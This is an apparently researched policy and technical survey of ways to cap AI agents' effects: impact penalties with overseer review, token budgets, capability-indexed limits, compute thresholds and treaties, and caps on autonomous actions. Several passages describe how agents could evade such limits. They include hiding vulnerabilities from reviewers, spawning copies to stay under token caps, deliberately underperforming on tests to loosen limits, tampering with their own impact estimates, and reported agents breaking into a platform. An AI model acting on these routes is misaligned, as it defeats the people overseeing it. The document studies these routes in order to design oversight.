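The system stayed close to its targets, but at 5% it solved only half as many issues as the unlimited agent and beat the coin toss by no more than four issues out of 300. The guarantee holds even if reviewers are bad at spotting vulnerabilities, because λ then rises until the system mostly picks the baseline. Meeting the target is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. The amount of useful work that remains is a better test, and by that measure the reviewers seem to have added little.

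The results were better in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that score unethical choices. In one game, a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a 10% target cut them from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. Both results beat the expected results of choosing randomly between the unlimited agent and the baseline before each game, although rewards varied a lot between runs.

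Adjusting λ also helped when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where the risk of harming animals rose and fell with the seasons. Their method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP, at nearly equal rates of harm.

### Whether the ceiling depends on capability

An absolute ceiling is attractive because it shouldn't need adjusting when a more capable model arrives. AUP in its usual form doesn't meet this standard, because it divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. In the crate example, a loss of 6 out of 20 led to a penalty of 0.20. If a more capable agent could earn 200 on the same goals, the penalty for the same loss of 6 would be only 0.02. Turner and colleagues mention dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, but the agent would still estimate that penalty itself.

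When a ceiling relies on the agent's own estimates, greater capability both strengthens and weakens it. A weak agent may not foresee the effects of its actions. For example, it will score deleting a file as harmless if it doesn't know the file is the only copy. A more capable agent makes fewer such mistakes, so its ceiling works better against accidents, but it is also better at finding actions with large effects and low scores. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI might alter the part of itself that estimates probabilities, and so change what R measures. They also note that a powerful enough AI could take control of the world and then set all the measured facts to whatever values it liked, so their measure has to stop the AI before it takes control.

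Some actions are small by almost any measure but still matter enormously. An AI's advice is useful only if it has some effect, so one of Armstrong and Levinstein's designs leaves the content of its message out of the impact calculation. The design blocks other routes to influence, but they note that the message can still be very dangerous. A more persuasive AI could do more harm with a message of the same length.

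Overman and Bayati's analysis shows how costly such disguises can be. Let B be the largest advantage that any action has over the baseline in the agent's own score, and κ the smallest penalty that the overseers' scores give to any harmful action. A weight of

λ = B/κ

is enough to rule out all harmful actions. Suppose B is 1 and the least suspicious harmful patch has a penalty of 1, so that λ = 1 is enough. If a more capable agent learns to write vulnerabilities with a penalty of only 0.01, λ may have to rise to 100. A harmless patch with a penalty of 0.1 would then need an advantage of more than 10 to be chosen, and none has an advantage above 1. The developer can keep the limit safe as the agent improves, but loses more and more useful work unless the overseers improve too.

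A ceiling depends less on the agent's capability when a system outside the agent measures and enforces it. A bank can refuse payments above $10,000 without knowing anything about the agent that requested them. But such a ceiling covers only what the outside system controls, and a bank can't stop the agent from deleting files or misleading a customer.

### Effects that nobody can observe

A broader objection is that nobody can observe enough of the world to measure impact. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that impact measures work in gridworlds because the state is known, while agents in the real world see only a small part of their surroundings. People also don't know which features of the world would warn of a global catastrophe, so they can't monitor only those features. And a long series of individually acceptable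 actions can lead to an unsafe state. Osogami would instead cap the number of actions an agent may take without human involvement, since actions are easy to observe.

This objection has several replies. The AI doesn't need to measure Armstrong and Levinstein's facts precisely, because it only has to estimate how its presence changes their probabilities. In SafeLife, the agent saw only a 25-by-25-square window around itself and still did less damage in all four tasks. Nayebi adapts AUP to hidden states by comparing what the agent believes before and after an action. In Overman and Bayati's method, the overseers score proposed actions and don't need to see the whole environment.

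These replies show that an agent can reduce side effects without observing everything. They are less convincing for a ceiling, which has to hold for the worst effects, including those the agent and its overseers miss. A measure based on beliefs doesn't count an effect that the agent never suspects. Nayebi says current signals for honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for hours with tools will need better training data. In Overman and Bayati's approach, the loss has the same problem, because someone still has to notice the harm afterward. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review of the field, concludes that even defining low impact remains difficult.

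A partial answer is to run the agent where it has fewer hidden effects, such as on a copy of a database with no internet connection. The developer can then inspect the agent's changes before applying them to the real database. This makes impact much easier to measure, but it rules out work that has to happen in the outside world.

### A ratio limit and a damage cap together

Suppose an agent maintains payment software for a chain of shops. Its reference policy does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and the agent works under a likelihood-ratio limit of 10 (q = 0.1). The worst possible error would cost $1 billion. The company could test each change in a single shop and have its bank block large transfers, so no decision can do more than $10,000 of damage. The table applies the bound Hp/q to each decision.

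| Damage cap | Expected harm without the ratio limit | Expected harm with the ratio limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to $1 billion | Up to $1 million |
| $10,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10 |

Without the ratio limit, an agent with a bad enough proxy might choose the worst action every time, so the only bound on the harm is how much damage that action can do. With both limits, the bound is a hundred-thousandth of the bound under the ratio limit alone.

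The cap also protects the company if its estimate of p is wrong. If a better reference does harm ten times as often, the bound with both limits rises from $10 to $100. Even if the company knows nothing about p, expected harm can't exceed $10,000 per decision, whereas with only the ratio limit, losses could reach $1 billion.

The cap has to be extremely reliable, however. If it fails in a fraction f of the reference's harmful actions, and those failures can cost the full $1 billion, they add up to

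$1 billion × 1/10,000 × 10 × f = $1 million × f

to the expected harm. To keep this below $10, the cap must fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmful actions. The ratio limit helps here too. An unrestricted optimizer could look for the one flaw in the bank's controls and use it every time, but with the ratio limit, it can use the flaw at most ten times as often as the reference would.

If the cap never fails, the expected harm over 1,000 decisions is at most $10,000, but the worst case is $10 million because the cap applies to each decision separately. A lifetime cap of $10,000 would remove that risk, though a single bad accident could use up the allowance and end the agent's work. Either cap also slows good changes. An update that would save every shop money has to start in one shop, and someone has to check the results before the agent can install it in the next.

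## Token budgets for agents: what a fixed ceiling allows as models improve

Tokens are much easier to count than effects. A developer can stop an agent at 5 million tokens without knowing what it was trying to do, but a better model gets more done with the same 5 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how much more a better model gets done. Its results also matter to a developer who would rather tie an agent's limits to a capability index, because the index depends on how many tokens the agent had during testing.

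The study is about test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. This is separate from the training compute that some laws use as a threshold.

### Raising the budget step by step

AISI ran frontier models at token budgets from low to very high and recorded how success changed with the budget. An agent can use a larger budget for one long attempt, which leaves room to explore and fix mistakes, or for several shorter attempts, only one of which has to succeed.

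On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, agents' success rate rose steadily with the token budget. Agents needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some of those. The latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million. The Last Ones, an AISI practice network, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

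Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, raising the limit to 5 million improved performance by about 22%.

AISI expresses cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes at a stated success rate. The figures below are for an 80% success rate.

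| Model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Raising the token budget twentyfold multiplied the horizon by six in the first row and by seven in the second. The gap between the two rows grew from 80 minutes at the lower budget to 10 hours at the higher one. AISI found more generally that newer models gain more from extra tokens.

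Suppose a developer decided that a 4-hour horizon was acceptable and so gave the weaker model 50 million tokens. If the stronger model's horizon rises between the two budgets as a straight line on logarithmic scales, it reaches 4 hours with about 7 million tokens. After switching models, the developer would have to cut the ceiling to about a seventh of its original size to allow the same length of task.

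### Long tasks run out first

AISI also looked up the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each task, and compared this with the time a person would need. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In both sets,

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b,

where c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1. The variation around this trend is large.

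Suppose a one-hour task needs at least 1 million tokens. A ceiling of 5 million rules out tasks longer than 5 hours if b is 1, or 10 hours if b is 0.7. It also gives a one-hour task five times the minimum. If a new model needs half as many tokens for every task, the same ceiling allows tasks of up to 10 hours if b is 1, or 27 hours if b is 0.7.

AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. That is a millionfold rise from a minute to a week, much steeper than AISI's own formula gives. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with b at 1 the formula gives only a 2,400-fold rise in tokens. The formula may not hold over so wide a range, and a developer shouldn't use it to set a ceiling for week-long tasks.

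A token ceiling is therefore most useful against harms that take a lot of work, such as breaking into a well-defended network. It hardly helps against quick ones, since an agent can delete a company's database with a single command. A ceiling also makes agents less useful for long projects. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A ceiling of 50 million would have stopped a billion-token run after a twentieth of its tokens.

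### Where extra tokens make little difference

On HealthBench, a set of health care tasks, the performance of every model in AISI's study leveled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

The benefit of a larger budget varies even within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an offensive benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS v1. Success on Cybench rose with both money and tokens. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with less of both, and spending more brought no meaningful improvement. If this held generally, a tight ceiling would hinder attackers more than defenders, though one benchmark on each side is weak evidence.

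New models don't always use tokens better. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Lowering the ceiling because the average has improved may therefore leave a new model unable to finish some tasks that earlier models could complete.

The same ceiling can also restrict a weak model more than a strong one, although a safety limit should restrict the strong model more. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design the physical layout of analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A ceiling of 12 million tokens would be just above GPT-6 Astra's average but about a third of GLM-5.3's.

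### What counts toward the ceiling

Two developers who set the same token ceiling could easily be allowing very different amounts of work, because they may count tokens differently. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent 5 million tokens, but an output token counts as two new input tokens, and an input token that the system has already processed and stored counts as a tenth of a new one. If a new input token counts as one, an agent that rereads 20 million stored tokens, takes in 1 million new ones and writes 500,000 has used 4 million of its allowance, although the raw total is 21.5 million.

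The agents in that study could also call their own model through its API, and the tokens used in those calls counted toward the cap. Without that rule, an agent could hand its work to copies of itself and stay under the cap. Running a program that the agent has written on its own machine uses no tokens, so a token ceiling also needs a hardware limit. These agents were limited to one graphics processor and 10 hours.

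A ceiling in dollars avoids the question of how to weight tokens, but it loosens whenever token prices fall. If prices halve, the same money buys twice as many tokens. That would lengthen the current frontier's cyber horizon by about 57%, according to the interpolation used above.

The more important choice is whether the ceiling applies to each session or to everything a user runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For comparison, independent attempts gain exactly 400 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, because when one group of solutions is ten times as large as another from the same source, the larger group is ten times as likely to contain the best solution.

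The agents kept improving throughout the range tested, but eventually a developer would get more from starting a new session than from extending the old one. A generous cap on each session therefore takes away little capability if the user can start as many sessions as they like and can tell which result is best.

Sessions can also build on one another. Twelve sessions of 2.5 million tokens add up to the 30 million that The Last Ones required, so if each agent left good notes for the next, a cap on each session might not prevent the attack. Limits on each agent also don't bound what many agents can do together. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that cooperating agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

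A total ceiling closes these gaps if the developer can tell which agents belong to the same user or project. It is also much more restrictive. A company that shares 50 million tokens among 1,000 agents has only 50,000 for each.

### When the test budget is too small

A developer might instead keep the token ceiling fixed and shrink the optimization budget as measured capability rises. But measured capability depends on how many tokens the test allows. The current frontier has a cyber horizon of 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. If the developer tests at the lower figure but gives the agent 50 million tokens in use, the optimization budget will allow a larger departure from the reference policy than the agent's real ability justifies.

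A small test budget also understates how fast models improve. AISI previously estimated, at 2.5 million tokens per task, that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An index based on the smaller budget therefore understates capability more with each new model, even if the developer tests every model the same way.

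*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability. The exception was WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that these tight limits may explain the difference, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived. If the explanation is right, a ceiling on attempts and tools slows the growth of what agents can do, and a test with such a ceiling is a poor guide to agents that work without one.

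If an agent will have a hard limit of 2.5 million tokens in use, a test at 2.5 million measures the right thing, even if the score is low. The developer can therefore use the ceiling and the index together by fixing the ceiling first, testing the model at that ceiling, and setting the optimization budget from the result. Anyone who later raises the ceiling has to repeat the test.

Without a firm ceiling, the developer has to keep raising the test budget until a larger one no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget this takes, and whether runs with smaller budgets can predict the result.

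### How quickly an index goes out of date

A good test also ages. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. If the developer refreshes the index every six months, then just before each refresh the frontier has moved ahead of it by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2.

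The factor averages about 1.9 over the six months. Monthly updates would keep it below 1.3. If each test takes two months to run and report, an index updated every six months is up to eight months old, and the factor reaches 4.7. With AISI's older doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, the factor after six months is 2.4.

Suppose a quantilizer's reference policy has a harm rate of one in a million for every hour of its time horizon. This rule is invented, and the real relationship could be much steeper or hardly exist. The developer accepts harm in 1 out of 10,000 decisions, tests the reference policy with 2.5 million tokens, finds a horizon of 2 hours and therefore sets q at 0.02.

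| Situation | True horizon | q needed | Limit on harm at q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is right | 2 hours | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The test budget was too small | 14 hours | 0.14 | 7 in 10,000 |
| The test is also six months old | 44 hours | 0.44 | 22 in 10,000 |

Together the two errors make the limit 22 times too loose. The optimization budget is only about 3.1 nats too large, which might not look alarming to someone who considers 10 nats normal.

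The calendar matters less if the developer tests every new model before using it as a reference. The delay is then mainly a problem for limits that cover many models at once, such as a company-wide rule or a contract. The developer should also repeat the test whenever the agent gets better tools or more tokens.

### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

Updating the index is getting harder as models improve. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the tasks used to measure the original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, they no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

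Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because people have to complete them. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists complete each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding task design.

METR's new task set relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. This matters less if a developer uses the index to track the rate of improvement than if it relies on the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent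 error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Such an index is therefore better for comparing models than for showing what any one of them can do. A developer could measure the harm rate of one model directly and use the index only to decide how much to tighten the limit for the next. That adjustment could still be biased, because the doubling time could be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

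Equal ratios between time horizons do not always represent equal advances in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of human time. A schedule that tightens by a fixed amount per doubling would overreact to progress among weak models, such as those a developer might deliberately choose as a weaker reference. This problem largely disappears for models with horizons of several hours.

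Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 was still "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks like these, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving at them.

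An index based on checkable tasks may therefore be too high for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with companies' data on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam used horizons estimated from a different capability index rather than METR's direct measurements of the same models, so part of the gap could come from the conversion.

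If Naam is right, a developer who follows METR's chart will restrict agents more than their performance at office work would justify. The agents will be less useful, but it isn't clear that the developer should loosen the limit. An agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether it got in, and AISI found the largest gains from extra tokens in this kind of work, where agents can check their progress. The internal figures could therefore be a good guide to an agent's usefulness but a poor one to the damage it could do. A separate index for each dangerous skill would avoid the problem but require more tests.

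### Models that do badly on purpose

All these tests assume that the model is trying. A model that recognizes a test could deliberately fail the harder tasks, and a limit tied to its score would then be too loose. If a model with a true horizon of 14 hours scored 2 hours, the developer couldn't tell from the score whether it had failed on purpose or had too few tokens. A larger budget would reveal the missing ability only if the model had lacked tokens. If it was failing on purpose, its score might stay flat as the budget rose, and the developer could mistake 2 hours for the model's limit.

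METR checked whether GPT-5 was strategically underperforming when it tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped establish that it probably wasn't. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can inflate scores. OpenAI completed a checklist about the model at METR's request, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

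These checks need access that an outside tester may not have, and reading the model's reasoning works only if it writes down what it is doing. Tying limits to capability could make the problem worse, because a model that wanted more freedom would have a reason to score badly. A fixed token ceiling creates no such reason, because a low score doesn't raise it. The developer still has to test the model to know what it can do within the ceiling, but the ceiling stays the same even if the model hides some of its ability.

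## Compute thresholds and limits on autonomous operation in law and policy

Lawmakers can also choose between a fixed limit and one that changes with measured capability. Most fixed limits in AI law are set on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and a regulator can check it without judging what the model can do. The drawback is that the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year.

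### Thresholds that trigger duties

Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which Osogami quotes, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold triggers extra duties for the developer, such as evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, but it does not cap training compute. The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

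As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is well over the threshold, but the threshold doesn't prohibit training such a model.

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic supported SB 53 but has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that because the rules relied on 10²⁶ alone, they did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing models.

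David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is too low. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the objection that it would eventually cover many startups. Sacks also says leading models use about 100 times that much compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

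McCandlish and Sacks could both be right. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross a fixed compute threshold, while better algorithms let dangerous capabilities appear below it. A badly placed threshold does fairly little harm if it only triggers testing and paperwork for the developer of a harmless model, whereas a ceiling at the same level would prevent the developer from building the model.

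### A ceiling on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, proposes a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers could also train existing models further, using up to 10²³ FLOP. The 10²⁴ ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it.

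Verification starts with chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones. Governments would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones as manufacturers produce them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

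Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. If training uses half of that, an unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size reaches 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. The cluster limit therefore does little to stop someone from skipping the approval process, but breaking the ban would take years, at least with today's algorithms and a single cluster.

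The draft treaty would prevent the development of any general-purpose model that needs more compute than the limit allows, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would also impose costs on industry, risk leaking sensitive information and give governments powers they could abuse. They see no political will for it yet.

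They still argue for a ceiling, on the grounds that nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous. A compute limit applies before the model exists, while a test of the finished model could come too late. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

### How quickly a fixed number erodes

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After t years, a fixed limit of C operations therefore buys what once took

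C × 6ᵗ.

Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. The table applies both rates to a limit of 10²⁵ and shows how low the limit would have to go, at the faster rate, to keep the permitted capability the same.

| Years after the rule | What 10²⁵ buys at 3× a year | What 10²⁵ buys at 6× a year | Limit needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
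| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the sixfold rate, cutting a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, as Anthropic proposes, makes up for about 15 months of progress.

Algorithmic progress also weakens verification. The four-year run on 16 chips would take 41 days with algorithms from two years later. To keep it at four years, the treaty would have to lower the unmonitored limit to less than half a chip or, at the threefold rate, to fewer than two chips. Scher and colleagues worry that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

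They therefore want to restrict research on better training methods as well. Monitored runs could use only techniques from an approved list, and governments would interview the researchers capable of such work, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. Training efficiency can also improve much faster than its average rate. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

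The sixfold figure may overstate how much a very low ceiling erodes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. Someone training secretly on a few chips may therefore not get the full benefit of progress measured on the largest models.

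### What Anthropic says about compute

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, gave new evidence that compute is a poor guide to capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research.

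Anthropic has a stake in this argument. The figures make it look efficient, and Kaplan was answering a proposal from a rival, OpenAI, for limits that would apply to Anthropic's future models. But McCandlish said that a 10²⁵ threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it needs less compute than they do. That makes its support for the lower threshold somewhat more credible.

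backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure looked like very bad news for treaties that rely on verifying compute. A reply pointed out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. The treaty's ceiling is also 100 times lower, at 10²⁴. But if the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need less than 10²⁴ in about 2.6 years, so the research ban matters at least as much as the ceiling.

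OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based mainly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same, and a company can measure it before the riskier stages of training.

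Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A company could also make its model's loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining. This would have almost no commercial cost because customers don't pay for low loss.

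A loss limit might also push companies toward smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, four recent models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges, because the largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

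Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

### Counting research compute instead

If single training runs reveal so little, a regulator could instead limit the total compute a company uses to improve its models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of all compute serves customers. Companies would log every workload in GPU-hours, the hours that each chip is in use. Dean and Larsen think that a basic audit would be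 too easy to cheat but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

How much this would slow progress depends on how far researchers, human or AI, can make up for lost compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labor stayed the same, cutting research compute from 66 units to 20 would slow progress by about 42%. But because the limit is on a share of compute, research compute would return to 66 units if the company's total compute then grew 3.3-fold. An absolute ceiling, such as a cap in GPU-hours, would prevent this.

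The regulator would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than let companies relabel work that speeds up AI progress. As a result, some useful research, including safety research, would probably use up part of the allowance.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

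None of these limits covers what an agent does after training. Osogami argues that training thresholds don't account for the reasoning an agent does while it works, and that agents that keep learning make it hard to separate training from use. Osogami prefers a cap on unsupervised actions to impact measures, and this cap would apply in both cases.

A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the longest sequence of actions it may take alone, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit on length could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leave out the tokens an agent generates while reasoning. If several agents work together, their actions would count together toward the limit. An agent that reached the limit would shut down or continue under close human supervision.

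In its simplest form, the rule allows sequences of T actions once there is enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions are very safe. Osogami compares this to accepting models trained with 10²⁵ operations because models trained with 10²⁴ have proved safe. The steps are very different in size, since the rule adds one action while the compute example multiplies operations by ten. Extending the limit one action at a time would also be extremely slow, and many small risks could still add up. If each extra action raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, no single extension would look alarming, but a thousand extensions would raise it by about one in a thousand.

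The number of actions is easy to check, but one logged action can cover many. An agent with command-line access can start a program that sends 10,000 emails, and the log may show one action. Osogami responds that developers must define a set of actions that are each safe in normal conditions, and that an agent whose possible actions are too open-ended for this isn't ready for use. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out many of today's coding agents.

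Agents that qualified would need a lot of human attention. Suppose a job takes 5,000 counted actions, the limit is 100, and a person can approve each further batch in ten minutes. The job then needs 49 approvals, or about eight hours of someone's time. Osogami intends the proposal to slow the growth of autonomy. Its main advantage is that the regulator doesn't need to know how capable the agent is, or to observe the whole world, as an impact measure might require. Osogami acknowledges that unplanned cooperation between agents remains an unsolved problem.

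### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would limit a model's tendency to act on its own, which they call agency and treat as separate from intelligence. They divide it into three parts:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently the system sticks to its preferences across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance.
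- Goal persistence is how hard it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

To measure each part, they would train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from the model's internal activity. A second probe would supply a direction v in which to push that activity. If h is the activity at some layer of the network, the system replaces it with

h + αv,

and adjusts α until the first probe's reading reaches the chosen level, between −1 and 1. The result is a "slider" for each part of agency. Suppose an agent's persistence reads 0.8 and the law allows 0.2. The system would push the activity along v until the reading fell to 0.2.

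Regulators could then require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban any agent above a certain level. Insurers could charge more to cover agents with high readings. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, so that the agent stays reliable. A research assistant could have more independence.

A very capable model that acted less on its own could still be useful as an adviser. But the same persistence that helps an agent get around a security control also helps it fix a difficult bug, so a less persistent agent would probably fail at some of the long tasks that make agents valuable. A less independent agent would also interrupt people more often.

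Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the sliders on agents. They hope to make a reading mean the same thing in every model by calibrating it on a standard set of tests. Until someone shows that this works, a ceiling of 0.2 is much less fixed than a ceiling of 100 actions, because the meaning of 0.2 depends on the probe and on how each model represents agency. Boddy and Joseph expect internal readings to resist deception better than a model's answers do, but a model might learn to pursue goals in a way the probe doesn't detect.

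### Safeguards tied to measured capability

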